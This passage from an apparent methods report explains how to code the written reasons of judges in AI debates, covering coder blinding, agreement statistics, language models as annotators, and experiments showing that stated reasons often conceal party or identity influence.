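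| Prior belief | Something the judge already thought or knew | "I've always thought $15 was too much for round here." |
| Trust in a source | The reliability of a debater, study or sponsor | "A restaurant lobby paid for that study." |
| Own group | What the judge's own side thinks or gains | "My party has been against this from the start." |
| Opposing group | What the other side thinks or gains | "I'm not handing the Democrats a win." |
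| Debater's manner | Tone or style | "B was smug." |

Own group and opposing group are identity considerations, and the six codes from evidence to trust in a source are substantive considerations. Manner is neither, because a smug debater may be right and may belong to either group. To give every text at least one code, a codebook also needs "other", for reasons that fit none of the nine, and "no reason given", for texts such as "A was better".

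### Rules for hard cases

Some judges state a value in party language: "As a conservative, I think wages are between worker and employer." A coder can cross out the words about the group and check whether a reason about the question remains. In this example one does, so the code is "value". If the judge had written "I went with the conservative position", no reason would remain, and the code would be "own group".

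That rule determines the code but not what the judge meant, because the phrase "as a conservative" may have been the important part. Coders should therefore also flag any value expressed in party language. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) recommends reporting a range when some texts have more than one defensible reading. If 18 of 200 texts clearly contain an identity consideration and 14 others contain only a flagged value, the share with an identity consideration is between 9 and 16 percent. A single figure would look more precise but would depend on how the researcher happened to word the rule.

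Distrust of a lobby is hard to code for a different reason, since "A restaurant lobby paid for that study" might express sensible caution or dislike of business owners. The coder should look at the judge's stated grounds. If the judge mentions a financial interest or a record that a reader of either party could check, the code is trust in a source. If a Democrat objects only to the lobby's side, as in "that lobby is full of Republicans", the code is opposing group. A judge who gives both grounds gets both codes.

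Coders need the debate transcript to distinguish evidence from prior belief. If a judge mentions a diner that cut its hours and neither debater mentioned one, that fact came from what the judge already believed.

Finally, coders should code only what the judge wrote. A remark such as "typical" goes under "other", however obvious its meaning seems.

Dale's justification now gets three codes. The restaurant hours are coded as evidence. The freedom to settle a wage is coded as a value, with no flag because he doesn't mention a group. His distrust of the Democrats is coded as opposing group. He refers loosely to a record when he writes "never cared about towns like mine", but he doesn't name a vote or a promise that anyone could check. If he had written that the same sponsors once promised his town a clinic and never built it, the code would have been trust in a source.

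Another coder might notice "towns like mine" and choose the code "own group". Both codes belong to the broad category of identity considerations, so the two coders agree on the category but disagree on the narrower code. Researchers should report agreement at both levels.

Coding real justifications will require more rules. One of Rahman and colleagues' judges wrote "I agree with AI" before giving a reason. That phrase could express trust in the AI or restate the verdict. Either reading would be defensible as long as every coder used the same one.

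### Hiding the judge's party from the coders

A coder who knows nothing about Dale will probably read his sentence about workers and employers as a principle. A coder who knows that he is a Republican may read it as a slogan, and one who also knows that he ruled for A may read it as an excuse. If those last two coders code it as "own group", a finding that Republicans often give identity reasons would come partly from the coders' expectations. Blinding prevents this by hiding the judge's party and verdict from the coders.

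An Austrian experiment shows that such expectations can affect coding. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, gave ten coders 200 statements on immigration from election manifestos, such as "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy." They randomly labelled each statement with a party's name or left it unlabelled. Coders read statements as friendlier to immigration when they carried the Greens' name, and as more hostile when they carried the name of the far-right Freedom Party. The names of the two centrist parties had no detectable effect. Coders seemed to rely on the party's name when the statement itself was ambiguous, and ambiguous reasons also cause the most trouble in a debate codebook.

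Party names can affect language models even more than human coders. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, gave the same statements to four models from OpenAI and Meta, and the centrist parties' names affected the models' codes too. In matching analyses, the Greens' name made a "positive" code 22 percentage points more likely from human coders and about 46 points more likely from the models. The models' shift was 14 points in a more cautious analysis, so it isn't clear how much more biased than people they were. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

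The basic precautions are easy to take. *Online Appendix. Coding Design for Open-Ended Responses* describes how two students coded answers about a country's most serious problem. They worked independently from a spreadsheet that listed the answers in random order and left out which version of the survey each person had taken. A spreadsheet of debate judges' reasons should also leave out each judge's party, verdict and confidence.

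The justification is harder to blind because Dale names the Democrats and praises debater A. A researcher could replace the parties' names with "party X" and "party Y", and the debaters' labels with "one debater" and "the other debater", in both the justification and the transcript. The coder would then record only that the judge complained about party X. A program with Dale's party on file could later recode this as "opposing group".

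Masking will never be perfect, since a phrase such as "towns like mine" suggests a rural judge. A good check is to have coders guess each judge's party after they finish coding. If the judges are evenly split between two parties and coders guess right much more than half the time, the judges' party could have influenced the coding.

### Measuring agreement

Two coders have read 200 justifications and recorded whether each one contains an identity consideration. (The numbers are invented.)

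| | Coder 2: yes | Coder 2: no |
|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: yes | 12 | 10 |
| Coder 1: no | 6 | 172 |

The two coders agree on 184 of the 200 texts, or 92 percent. Identity considerations are rare here, so in most of these cases both answered no. A coder who answered no every time, without reading the texts, would agree with coder 1 on 178 of them, or 89 percent. The students in the survey study trained until they reached 90 percent agreement, which would be a very weak test for a code this rare.

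Cohen's kappa, the usual measure for two coders, subtracts the agreement they would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Coder 1 said yes to 22 texts (11 percent) and coder 2 to 18 (9 percent). If each had assigned those answers at random, they would have agreed on yes for about 1 percent of the texts (0.11 × 0.09) and on no for about 81 percent (0.89 × 0.91). Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1, and the coder who always said no would get 0.

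For a code that half of the texts contain, chance agreement would be only 0.50, and the same 92 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.84. In the example, the coders agreed on only 12 of the 28 texts in which at least one of them saw an identity consideration. If the study is mainly about those texts, the kappa of 0.56 describes the coders' agreement better than 92 percent does, although some researchers find kappa unfair to rare codes.

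Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead, and it also works for three or more coders and when some of them have skipped texts:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Here the coders disagreed on 8 percent of the texts. Together they gave 40 yeses and 360 noes, and two labels drawn at random from these 400 would differ 18 percent of the time. So alpha is 1 − 0.08/0.18, or about 0.56 again. The two measures differ more when one coder says yes much more often than the other.

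Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, considers values above 0.8 satisfactory and values below 0.67 poor, as Vallejo Vera and Driggers note. By that standard, the coders in the example should not go on to the next batch yet. Their kappa is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.36 to 0.75. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports a real case of an imprecise kappa. Two people coded a random sample of 100 open-ended answers for a feature that each found in only 9 to 13 answers. Their kappa was 0.80, but the interval ran from 0.56 to 0.96.

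When agreement is poor, the 16 disputed texts are the most useful ones to read. Perhaps coder 1 said yes to every value in party language and coder 2 never did, in which case the rule needs rewriting. Nakamura and two colleagues coded 100 texts for mentions of an adversary's domestic politics and reached an alpha of only about 0.27. They then wrote clearer definitions, with rules for mixed cases, coded the same texts again and reached 0.64. Having seen the texts before may have helped them, but most of the language models they tested also improved, with no memory of the first attempt. A debate researcher should still test the new rules on fresh texts.

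ANES recommends that coders work without discussing the texts, and that one person answer their questions and send each answer to all of them. Once every text has two codes, the coders explain their disagreements to each other and agree on a final code. The published kappa or alpha should be calculated from the codes assigned before that discussion, since afterwards agreement is complete by design. Many well-known data sets don't meet this standard. *Coder reliability and misclassification in the human coding of party manifestos* points out that nearly every manifesto in the main international collection was coded only once, by one coder, so there is no second set of codes to compare.

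Even perfect agreement shows only that coders read a text the same way. Every coder would assign the evidence code to Ellen, who ruled on party lines but cited restaurant hours. More training wouldn't help them detect the party's influence, because her text doesn't mention it. To find out whether a stated reason drove the verdict, researchers have to compare the codes with influences measured from the verdicts.

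### Language models as coders

Coding 900 justifications at a minute each would take one person a tedious but possible 15 hours. Language models make much larger collections practical, as Wurgaft and colleagues found with think-aloud transcripts. Models can also suggest the categories. In *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 and human coders each grouped survey answers without a ready-made codebook. On a scale where 1 means identical groups and 0 means chance-level agreement, the model's groups matched the human coders' at 0.61 on average, compared with 0.68 between human coders.

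The study by von der Heyde and colleagues is the closest to coding a judge's reasons, because its texts are also short explanations of a choice. Two experts had sorted 5,072 answers about why people take part in the German panel into 22 categories, with a kappa of 0.91. The researchers then scored three models from 2024 against the experts using F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the answers that belong in a category and puts few others there. Averaged over all categories, GPT-4o scored about 0.7 and the two smaller models less.

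Scores varied widely by category. All three models scored around 0.9 on plain reasons such as money, interest and fun, but between 0.02 and 0.3 on "other", "no reason" and remaining features of the survey. As a result, some categories looked much rarer than they were. Further training on 4,048 of the experts' codes raised GPT-4o's score to 0.87 on the remaining answers and corrected the estimated share of each category. But coding 4,000 justifications by hand so that a model can code another 1,000 would save little work.

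Newer models do about as well as people who haven't trained together. Nakamura and colleagues coded 100 texts for each of 14 tasks from published political science and compared their codes with those of 13 models, the latest from April 2026. On the seven tasks where the three researchers agreed most, their alpha averaged 0.61, and agreement between them and all but the oldest model ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. On the other seven tasks, the researchers' alpha fell to 0.28, and those models' agreement with them fell to between 0.29 and 0.44. The researchers' alpha was 0.87 for negative campaigning but −0.02, no better than chance, for emotive rhetoric, so a code such as "debater's manner" may need especially careful rules.

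The models also tended to code differently the same texts that divided the researchers. This suggests that running several models on the justifications and reading the ones they code differently could improve a codebook with little effort. Texts that all the models code the same way need less attention, but the shared code may still be wrong. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) describes a study that accepted a code without further review whenever three models gave the same one, as they did for 59 percent of answers. It adds that this agreement shows that the coding is reliable, not that it matches human judgment.

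Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025), in *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?*, found that different models made similar errors when coding text. They used 20 combinations of model and prompt to code whether 2,459 comments on YouTube news videos were rational. Most combinations matched the human codes about 85 percent of the time. The human codes showed no significant relation between whether a video was satire and whether its comments were rational. All 20 sets of model codes showed a positive relation, and most differed significantly from the human result. Because the models' codes matched each other more than they matched the human codes, a majority vote among the models would have kept much of the error. Choosing the combination with the best F1 score would have increased the error, because for this code the combinations with higher scores gave results further from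 the human one.

People can share errors too. In the education study *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had three trained people and five models apply 72 codes to teachers' messages to an AI tool. The models' codes overlapped less with the people's than the people's did with each other (0.30 against 0.52, where 1 is complete overlap). An expert then compared 855 pairs of codings without knowing who or what had produced them, and preferred human and model codings about equally often. For several codes, the expert rejected readings that the people had agreed on. The three people had discussed borderline cases during training and may have picked up the same habits. Only one expert judged the codings, but the results are a reason to be careful about treating every departure from the human codes as a mistake.

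For debate, political bias is a bigger worry than average accuracy. Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, compared human and model judgments of the ideology of news articles. The effect of an article's tone on its perceived ideology was regularly larger in codes from models with no extra training than in the human codes. Chatterjee concluded that model codes may be good enough to show whether an effect exists and its direction, but not its size.

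A debate researcher can test the model for bias by giving it each justification twice, once as written and once with the parties' names swapped. "I don't trust the Democrats behind this bill" and "I don't trust the Republicans behind this bill" should both be coded as complaints about a party. If the model codes 90 of 100 such complaints about Democrats this way but 70 of the swapped versions, it would make Republican judges look more partisan than Democratic judges who made the same complaints about Republicans.

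Small errors of this kind can change a study's conclusions. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 coding tasks with 18 models and used the codes to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the most capable models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31 percent of the hypotheses, more often by missing a real effect than by finding a false one. The risk ranged from 5 percent for detecting humour to over 65 percent for classifying ideology with some models. A dishonest researcher who tried a few models and reworded the prompt could have produced a false positive for 94 percent of the hypotheses where there was no effect. Researchers should therefore settle on the model and the prompt before looking at any results.

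### Correcting a share with a hand-coded sample

If a model's errors are known, a researcher can correct the share of texts it reports. Two figures are necessary. Sensitivity is the proportion of texts with an identity consideration that the model marks, and specificity is the proportion of texts without one that it leaves unmarked. People estimate both by coding a sample of the same texts by hand. The corrected share is then

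true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for AI systems that grade answers. It works equally well for codes. Suppose a model marks 125 of 1,000 justifications as containing an identity consideration, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The true share is (0.125 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.075 / 0.75, or 10 percent. The model found 80 of the 100 justifications that contain an identity consideration and wrongly marked 45 of the other 900.

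So the model overstated the share by a quarter although it correctly coded 95 percent of the texts without an identity consideration. This is typical of rare codes, because a small error rate applies to a large number of texts. With these error rates, the model would overstate the share whenever the true one was below 20 percent and understate it whenever the true one was above. The correction applies only to the total. It doesn't identify which 45 of the 125 marked texts are mistakes, so it doesn't establish whether the model coded Dale correctly.

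The hand-coded sample adds uncertainty. If people code a random sample of 200 justifications, only about 20 will contain an identity consideration, and Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 16 percent for the true share. More than half of that uncertainty comes from estimating specificity, so for a rare code, coders need to check plenty of texts that don't contain it. The formula also treats the human codes as correct, so if the coders' kappa is only 0.56, they should improve the codebook before applying it.

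Sampling from the texts that the model marked is a way to find more examples of a rare code. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) did something similar to compare two models on a code that applied to about 6 percent of texts, taking 50 that one model had marked and 50 that it had not. This is reasonable, but the results describe the sample and not the whole collection. In the example, if people checked 100 marked texts and 100 unmarked ones, they would find about 64 identity considerations among the marked texts and about 2 among the unmarked. Sensitivity would seem to be 64/66, or 97 percent, when it is really 80 percent. The 100 unmarked texts stand for 875, so the researcher has to give them more weight before calculating sensitivity or any other figure for the whole collection.

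Comparisons between groups need even more care because the model's error rates may differ between them. Suppose that 10 percent of Republican judges and 10 percent of Democratic judges mention identity, but the model finds 90 percent of the Republicans' mentions and only 60 percent of the Democrats'. With a specificity of 0.95 for both, it will report 13.5 percent for Republicans and 10.5 percent for Democrats. If the researcher corrects both figures with the average sensitivity of 0.75, they become 12.1 and 7.9 percent, and the false gap grows from 3 points to more than 4. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against sharing one hand-coded sample by default when comparing AI models. A debate researcher should likewise estimate the error rates separately for each party, and for each version of the debate if the party labels vary.

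With a few hundred justifications, coding everything by hand may be better than using a model. Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of reducing wrong conclusions, including statistical corrections more elaborate than this one. The corrections brought false positives down to the intended level, but some increased the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points. Using only 100 human codes kept false positives to around 10 percent, compared with 30 to 40 percent when researchers mixed human and model codes without correcting them. A sample that small will also miss many real effects, but two people could hand-code all 900 COVID-19 justifications in about a week.

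## Experiments that planted an influence and then read the reasons

To compare coded reasons with what drove a decision, researchers need decisions whose causes they know. They can create these by exposing randomly chosen people to an influence and comparing their decisions with everyone else's. They then check whether the stated reasons mention the influence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues planted padding and jargon in AI debates but measured only the verdicts. Researchers who also examined reasons have mostly studied decisions about welfare policies, a war-crimes appeal, and applications for jobs and college places.

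### A welfare policy with the parties swapped

Cohen, in *Party Over Policy* (2003), recruited strongly liberal and strongly conservative students who cared about welfare. He told them he was studying memory for current events and gave them what looked like a newspaper report on a new state welfare programme. In the generous version, a family with one child received almost $800 a month, plus food stamps, full medical insurance and help with housing, for up to eight years. In the stringent version, the family received $250 a month, with no food stamps or help with housing, and nothing after 18 months. No real programme was more generous than the first or harsher than the second.

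Half of the students read that 95 percent of House Democrats supported the plan and only 10 percent of House Republicans did. The other half read the reverse. Each report also quoted a politician from each party. The students then rated their support from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour), and these were the averages for the 72 whose answers Cohen analysed:

| | Own party in favour | Other party in favour |
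|---|---|---|
| Liberals, generous plan | 5.22 | 3.75 |
| Liberals, stringent plan | 5.70 | 2.55 |
| Conservatives, generous plan | 6.13 | 2.38 |
| Conservatives, stringent plan | 4.86 | 3.00 |

Across the two plans, backing from their own party raised liberals' support by 2.3 points and conservatives' by 2.8. The students did notice what the plans contained, since both groups preferred the generous plan when Republicans backed it and leaned towards the stringent one when Democrats did. This may be because people trust a party more when it goes against its usual position. But liberals were no more likely than conservatives to prefer the generous plan, although their principles suggest they would be.

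The students also rated how much four factors had contributed to their view, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (a great deal). They gave 5.88 to their own philosophy of government and 5.71 to the details of the proposal. Their experience with people on welfare got 3.33, and "what the typical Democrat or Republican believes" got the lowest rating, 3.25.

Cohen calls this a denial of party influence, but that is a little strong, because a student who denied any influence would have chosen 1. It is also unclear how many points of support a rating of 3.25 represents. In his later studies, he therefore added students who read about a policy without learning where the parties stood. No stated position could have influenced them, so their ratings serve as a baseline, as a decoy item does on a checklist.

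The second study had 54 liberal students. Those who knew only the plans' content preferred the generous plan, by 4.75 to 3.31. Those who read that Democrats backed the stringent plan or that Republicans backed the generous one preferred the stringent plan, by 5.00 to 3.20. Yet they rated the parties' influence at 3.46, compared with 2.91 among students who had read nothing about the parties. Students who said they knew a lot about welfare followed their party as much as the others did.

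That gap of about half a point appeared in all four comparisons of this kind. None was statistically significant, and Cohen concluded that people had little if any awareness of the influence. But each comparison involved only 28 to 54 people, and the four gaps were nearly identical. It therefore seems more likely that people had a little awareness than none, though so little that a coder could easily miss it.

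One of the four comparisons also tested whether students were hiding the influence. Its 29 liberal students sealed their unsigned answers in envelopes and put them in a box that visibly held other people's. Reading that Democrats opposed the generous plan lowered their support from 5.20 to 4.07, but their ratings of party influence hardly differed from those in the other studies. Deliberate concealment is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation, though the students may still have wanted to think of themselves as independent.

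For one test in the third study, conservative students read about both plans side by side, then spent three minutes listing their thoughts. Those who knew nothing of the parties' positions preferred the stringent plan, while those who read that Republicans backed the generous plan preferred that one. Two coders who did not know what each student had read classified the thoughts as positive, negative or neutral, and agreed closely. Their codes showed no detectable effect of party, even though party had reversed which plan the students preferred. Cohen suspected that three minutes was too short, and with only 28 students the test could have missed a fairly large difference.

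### How a party's position gets into the facts

The fourth study gave students more time and produced a clearer result. Cohen had 49 liberal students read about a programme that guaranteed job training and work to people on welfare. About half of them also read that Democrats opposed it and Republicans supported it. This information lowered average support from 4.97 to 3.67. The students then wrote editorials that they believed a policy institute would use to inform policy. Of those who had read nothing about the parties, 76 percent wrote in favour of the programme, compared with 29 percent of those who had read that Democrats opposed it.

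Two coders, again unaware of what each student had read, examined the editorials. Although all the students had read about the same programme, the coders found that 54 percent of those who knew of the Democrats' opposition described it as mainly harsh, compared with 16 percent of the others. Many who knew of the opposition pictured a scheme that would "dump beneficiaries into menial labor", while the others pictured one that would help poor people "find employment and support themselves".

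The values in the editorials changed too. Students without party information gave roughly equal weight to personal responsibility and to helping people in need. Those who knew that Democrats opposed the programme put more weight on helping people in need, which let them object that the programme made help conditional on work.

Under the nine-code scheme for debate justifications, a worry about menial labour would count as evidence or a prior belief, and a remark about the urgency of helping the poor as a value. An editorial containing only such reasons would get no identity code, and its writer could believe every word. So a sincere, substantive reason can reflect a group's influence.

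Students in this study who knew the Democrats' position rated the details of the programme as more influential (6.00) than the other students did (5.19). If debate judges behave similarly, many of those who insist most firmly that the evidence decided their verdict may have been influenced by party. On average, the students rated the influence of party lawmakers lower for themselves (3.43) than for fellow Democrats (5.24) or Republicans (5.61).

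The 200 imaginary minimum-wage judges can show how party could work entirely through evidence. Suppose that party affected only whether judges believed A's claim about restaurant hours, so that 80 of the 100 whose own party backed A believed it, but only 30 of the other 100. Suppose also that, in both groups, 90 percent of those who believed it ruled for A because of it, and 40 percent of those who doubted it ruled for A on other grounds. Then there are 72 + 8 = 80 verdicts for A in one group and 27 + 28 = 55 in the other, the same totals as before, and

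D = (0.80 − 0.30) × (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.25

The whole effect of party passes through a belief about restaurants. For many of these judges, party and the restaurant hours were both drivers. A coder might find no identity considerations in any of the 200 justifications and would have made no mistake. (A real party label would probably shift belief in a single claim by much less than 50 points, and would work through several beliefs at once.)

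It is less certain that party worked this way on Cohen's students. He found that the balance of positive and negative thoughts accounted for almost half of the effect of party on support. When he also took into account how liberal the programme seemed and which values the editorials stressed, no effect remained. But the same pattern could appear if students sided with their party first and described the programme harshly afterwards, as people who oppose a programme are likely to do. This doubt applies especially to the editorials, because each student chose to write on either a form for supporters or one for opponents.

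Some students in the study read a version that supported the programme with scientific evidence, while others read one that appealed to principle. When students knew that Democrats opposed the programme, they rated the appeals to principle as weaker but the scientific arguments as just as strong. Support for the programme fell with both versions, with no significant difference between them. So people may follow their party even when they admit that the other side's arguments are good. But with only about 12 students in each combination of conditions, the study could have missed a real difference between the versions.

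In a debate, a researcher could test this by having both debaters agree at the start on how many hours restaurants had cut. If all the imaginary judges then believed the claim, 90 percent would rule for A whichever party backed it, and D would fall to zero. If D stayed at 0.25, party must have affected the verdicts in some way other than by changing whether judges believed the claim.

### When policy details count for more

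Party overwhelmed policy content for Cohen's students, but in two experiments reported in Bullock's (2011) *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate*, policy information affected people's attitudes at least as much as cues from party leaders did. The cues also did not seem to stop people from thinking about the policy. Bullock adds that people rarely know even a little about real policies, so these results apply only when someone informs them.

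The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Cohen found that students who knew the parties' positions listed as many thoughts and remembered as many details as students who didn't. He accepted that a large enough difference in content could outweigh party, and suggested that liberals might reject a Democratic plan to abolish all welfare. His participants were committed partisans who read that the parties were almost unanimous, which probably made the cue unusually strong. But his two welfare plans were about as far apart as any real ones, so his result can't simply be due to similar content.

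*Policy over party* (NOMIS Foundation, 2026) reports two large experiments in which Ryan McKay and a colleague found that giving American adults policy details weakened the effect of party cues. Getting people to think harder made no measurable difference. This second result casts some doubt on the idea that judges would become less partisan if they had to pause or write reasons first. Support for that idea comes largely from Liu's experiment with Chinese judges.

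An AI debate gives judges a lot of information about the policy, so party may affect them less than it affected Cohen's students. But McKay and his colleague caution that some people may use policy details to work out which position suits their social group. For example, a judge who learns that a bill exempts family farms might decide that it sounds Republican, so removing party labels from the debate would not remove this influence.

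None of this shows that people report party influence accurately. If party decides 5 verdicts in 100 instead of 25, overseers have less to worry about, but the judges who gave those 5 verdicts may be just as likely to cite only restaurant hours as their reason.

### Two defendants and 32 federal judges

Professional judges have much more practice than students in setting irrelevant facts aside. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case from the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had organized supplies for an allied army in Bosnia, knowing that it was committing atrocities, and a trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting them. The question on appeal was whether the crime requires help "specifically directed" at the atrocities, which both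 sides agreed his was not.

The researchers randomly assigned which general each judge read about. Some judges read about Horvat, a Croat who deeply regretted the bloodshed and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. Others read about Vuković, a Serb who had mocked the tribunal and said his only regret was that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. Neither man's character affects what the law requires. The researchers also varied which earlier decision the judges could consult. One suggested that the law required specific direction, and the other rejected that requirement.

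Judges upheld the conviction in 7 of 17 cases when the defendant was Horvat and 13 of 15 when he was Vuković, a gap of 45 percentage points. The precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors the researchers surveyed had expected it to matter more than the defendant. Spamann and Klöhn report that the judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but did not mention the defendants' characteristics.

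The experiment's *Online Appendix*, which reproduces every judge's reasons, contains one small exception. A judge who upheld Horvat's conviction noticed his remorse but dismissed it, referring to "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over". No judge wrote that Horvat's remorse had helped him or that Vuković's remarks had hurt him. The researchers had promised not to record names, so the judges had little reason to fear being candid.

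Sympathy for a defendant may have affected how binding the precedent seemed to the judges. Five judges in Vuković's case discussed the decision that rejected the requirement. All five followed it, and one called it "persuasive and authoritative". Six judges discussed the same decision in Horvat's case, but only three followed it. One of the others concluded that the legal question was still "an open one". A coder would record a legal reason for all eleven. With so few judges, the difference between the cases could easily be chance.

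The 45-point gap is also uncertain. The *Online Appendix* marks three verdicts that judges seem to have entered by mistake, since their reasons argue for the opposite result. (This is a modest point in favour of collecting reasons.) Correcting those verdicts reduces the gap to 40 points. After also excluding the four judges whose reasons are missing or have other problems, 9 of 14 judges uphold Horvat's conviction and 13 of 14 uphold Vuković's, a gap of 29 points that could be due to chance in so small a sample.

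Larger follow-ups found weaker evidence of an effect. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, extended the experiment to 299 judges in seven countries, including the original American judges. The gap between the two defendants was 9 points, just short of statistical significance. Since the American judges accounted for much of it, the gap in the other six countries must have been roughly 5 or 6 points. Klerman and Spamann (2024) gave 61 federal judges a car accident case, under a plan registered in advance, and found no evidence that sympathy affected their decisions.

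The significance of the judges' silence depends on which of these figures is right. With a gap of 45 points, about 7 of the 13 judges who upheld Vuković's conviction would have reversed Horvat's, and none of the 7 mentioned the reason. With a gap of 5 points, the expected number is less than one, so the judges would have had almost nothing to report. The original experiment is therefore weak evidence that judges leave out their real reasons, but good evidence that their written reasons would not have revealed a large bias if there was one.

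It is also hard to know how far results from professional judges apply to the people who judge AI debates. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024), 91 students from elite law schools decided the same case as the judges. The law affected the students' decisions and sympathy did not, the reverse of the judges' results. The students' written reasons also differed from the judges'. *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* (Holste and Spamann, 2025) reviews such research and concludes that lay people mostly behave very differently from expert judges on legal tasks.

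### Citing a precedent or leaving it out

The precedent seemed to make no difference to the American judges' decisions, but 20 of the 29 who gave any reasons mentioned it, split evenly between following it and setting it aside. Precedent had more effect on Chinese judges who decided the same case, but they mentioned it less often. In *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019) randomly gave each of 48 judges one of three earlier decisions. Of the judges given a decision strongly in the defendant's favour, 60 percent reversed his conviction, compared with 18 percent of those given one weakly in his favour and 14 percent of those given one weakly against him. Only 29 percent of the 48 judges mentioned the precedent in their reasons.

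American courts expect judges to discuss precedent, while Chinese courts restrict it. So in both countries judges gave reasons that fit their profession's rules about what to write, and readers could learn little from them about what had affected the decision. Debate judges who are told to decide on the arguments may likewise give the reasons expected of them.

The two results are not strictly comparable, because the American judges never saw the strongest precedent, which came from a case with exactly the same facts. Nearly all of the effect in China came from that precedent. If the American judges had seen it, they might have followed it too, and their reasons would then have looked more accurate.

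A judge's mention of a factor may also be some evidence that it influenced the decision. Spamann and colleagues found that, among all 299 judges, a precedent against the defendant raised the share of convictions upheld by 5 or 6 points compared with a precedent in his favour. Among judges who mentioned the precedent, the difference was 10 or 11 points. The larger difference could be chance, but a similar comparison could be useful in debate research, with the effect of party measured separately among judges who mention it and judges who don't. Party might affect whether a judge mentions it, though, and then neither group would be comparable across versions of the debate.

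### Redefining merit to fit the candidate

In *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004) asked people to choose a construction foreman from a set of résumés. Two applicants stood out, one with more education and the other with more experience, so people could justify choosing either. The researchers randomly assigned which was the man and which the woman. People who favoured the man tended to inflate the importance of whichever qualification he had more of. Across six studies of hiring and college admissions, the researchers found that people used such reasons to mask the influence of gender or race. They argue that this made people look unbiased to themselves as well as to others.

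Each justification is reasonable when read alone, since education and experience are both good reasons to hire a foreman. The influence of gender appears only when a researcher compares the two arrangements. In an invented example, 70 of 100 people say experience matters most when the man has more of it, and 40 of 100 say so when the woman does. Gender has changed the stated criterion for about 30 people in 100, though none of them mentioned it.

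The same comparison would work for Dale's principle about wages. A researcher could count how many Republican judges appeal to the freedom to settle a wage when Republicans oppose the bill, and how many do when Republicans support it. Some of the difference would arise because judges defend whichever side they chose, so it would be better to ask them, before they give a verdict, how much that freedom matters. If their answers still depend on which side Republicans take, the judges can't merely be justifying a verdict they have already announced.

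In *Mixed Motives and Racial Bias* (Norton, Sommers and colleagues, 2006), participants favoured Black candidates over White ones in hypothetical college admissions decisions but justified their choices with information unrelated to race. Their levels of prejudice predicted both whom they chose and how they explained it. A second study found that such justifications also arose while people were evaluating the candidates, so they were not just strategic excuses produced afterwards. A think-aloud protocol might therefore record a sensible remark about grades even though race had helped prompt it.

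Sommers and Norton (2007) found a similar pattern in jury selection. People who played a prosecutor were more likely to reject a potential juror when he was Black, and they usually gave reasons unrelated to race.

A decision-maker who wants to look fair can also adjust the choices themselves. In *Colorblindness and Diversity*, Norton, Vandello and colleagues (2007) asked people to choose several times between candidates of different races. White participants who wanted to appear colour-blind preferred a diverse set, regardless of the candidates' qualifications. A judge deciding nine debates might likewise occasionally rule for the party they don't favour. An average over many debates could then understate how much party mattered in the ones the judge cared about.

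One remedy is to settle the criteria first. In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) had people assess men and women for jobs associated with one gender. People decided that the job called for whichever credentials a candidate of the preferred gender happened to have, rather than seeing the men and women as having different strengths. When they committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender, the discrimination disappeared. This is stronger evidence than the justifications alone, because changing when people set their criteria also changed whom they chose.

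Debate judges could similarly state, before they see any party labels, how much weight they will give to lost hours, total pay and freedom of contract. Researchers could then compare those weights with the reasons the judges give later. If Dale first says that total pay matters most and then rules for A based on restaurant hours alone, he has either learned something from the debate or changed his standard to suit a result.

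Fixing the weights in advance would probably work less well for the minimum wage than for an unfamiliar job. Dale already knows his party's position, so his initial weights may reflect it. Fixing them also doesn't stop that position from influencing how he sees the facts. Cohen's liberal students could have promised to judge the job programme by how well it helped the poor, and still have opposed it because they had come to picture menial labour. Judges would also need to commit to a standard of evidence, for example by rating the quality of a wage study before learning which side it supports.

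### Judgments in Kenyan appeals

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually can't plant an influence, but court procedures sometimes assign one almost at random. Choi, Harris and Shen-Bayh (2022), in *Ethnic Bias in Judicial Decision Making*, studied criminal appeals in Kenya, where courts assigned cases to judges in nearly this way. Judges were 3 to 5 percentage points more likely to grant an appeal when the appellant belonged to their own ethnic group.

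The researchers then compared the language of the written judgments and found that judges used more trust-related words about appellants of their own ethnicity. They interpret this as a sign of favouritism towards the judges' own group more than hostility to others. A coder looking for open statements of ethnic loyalty would miss it, because calling a witness reliable is a substantive reason.

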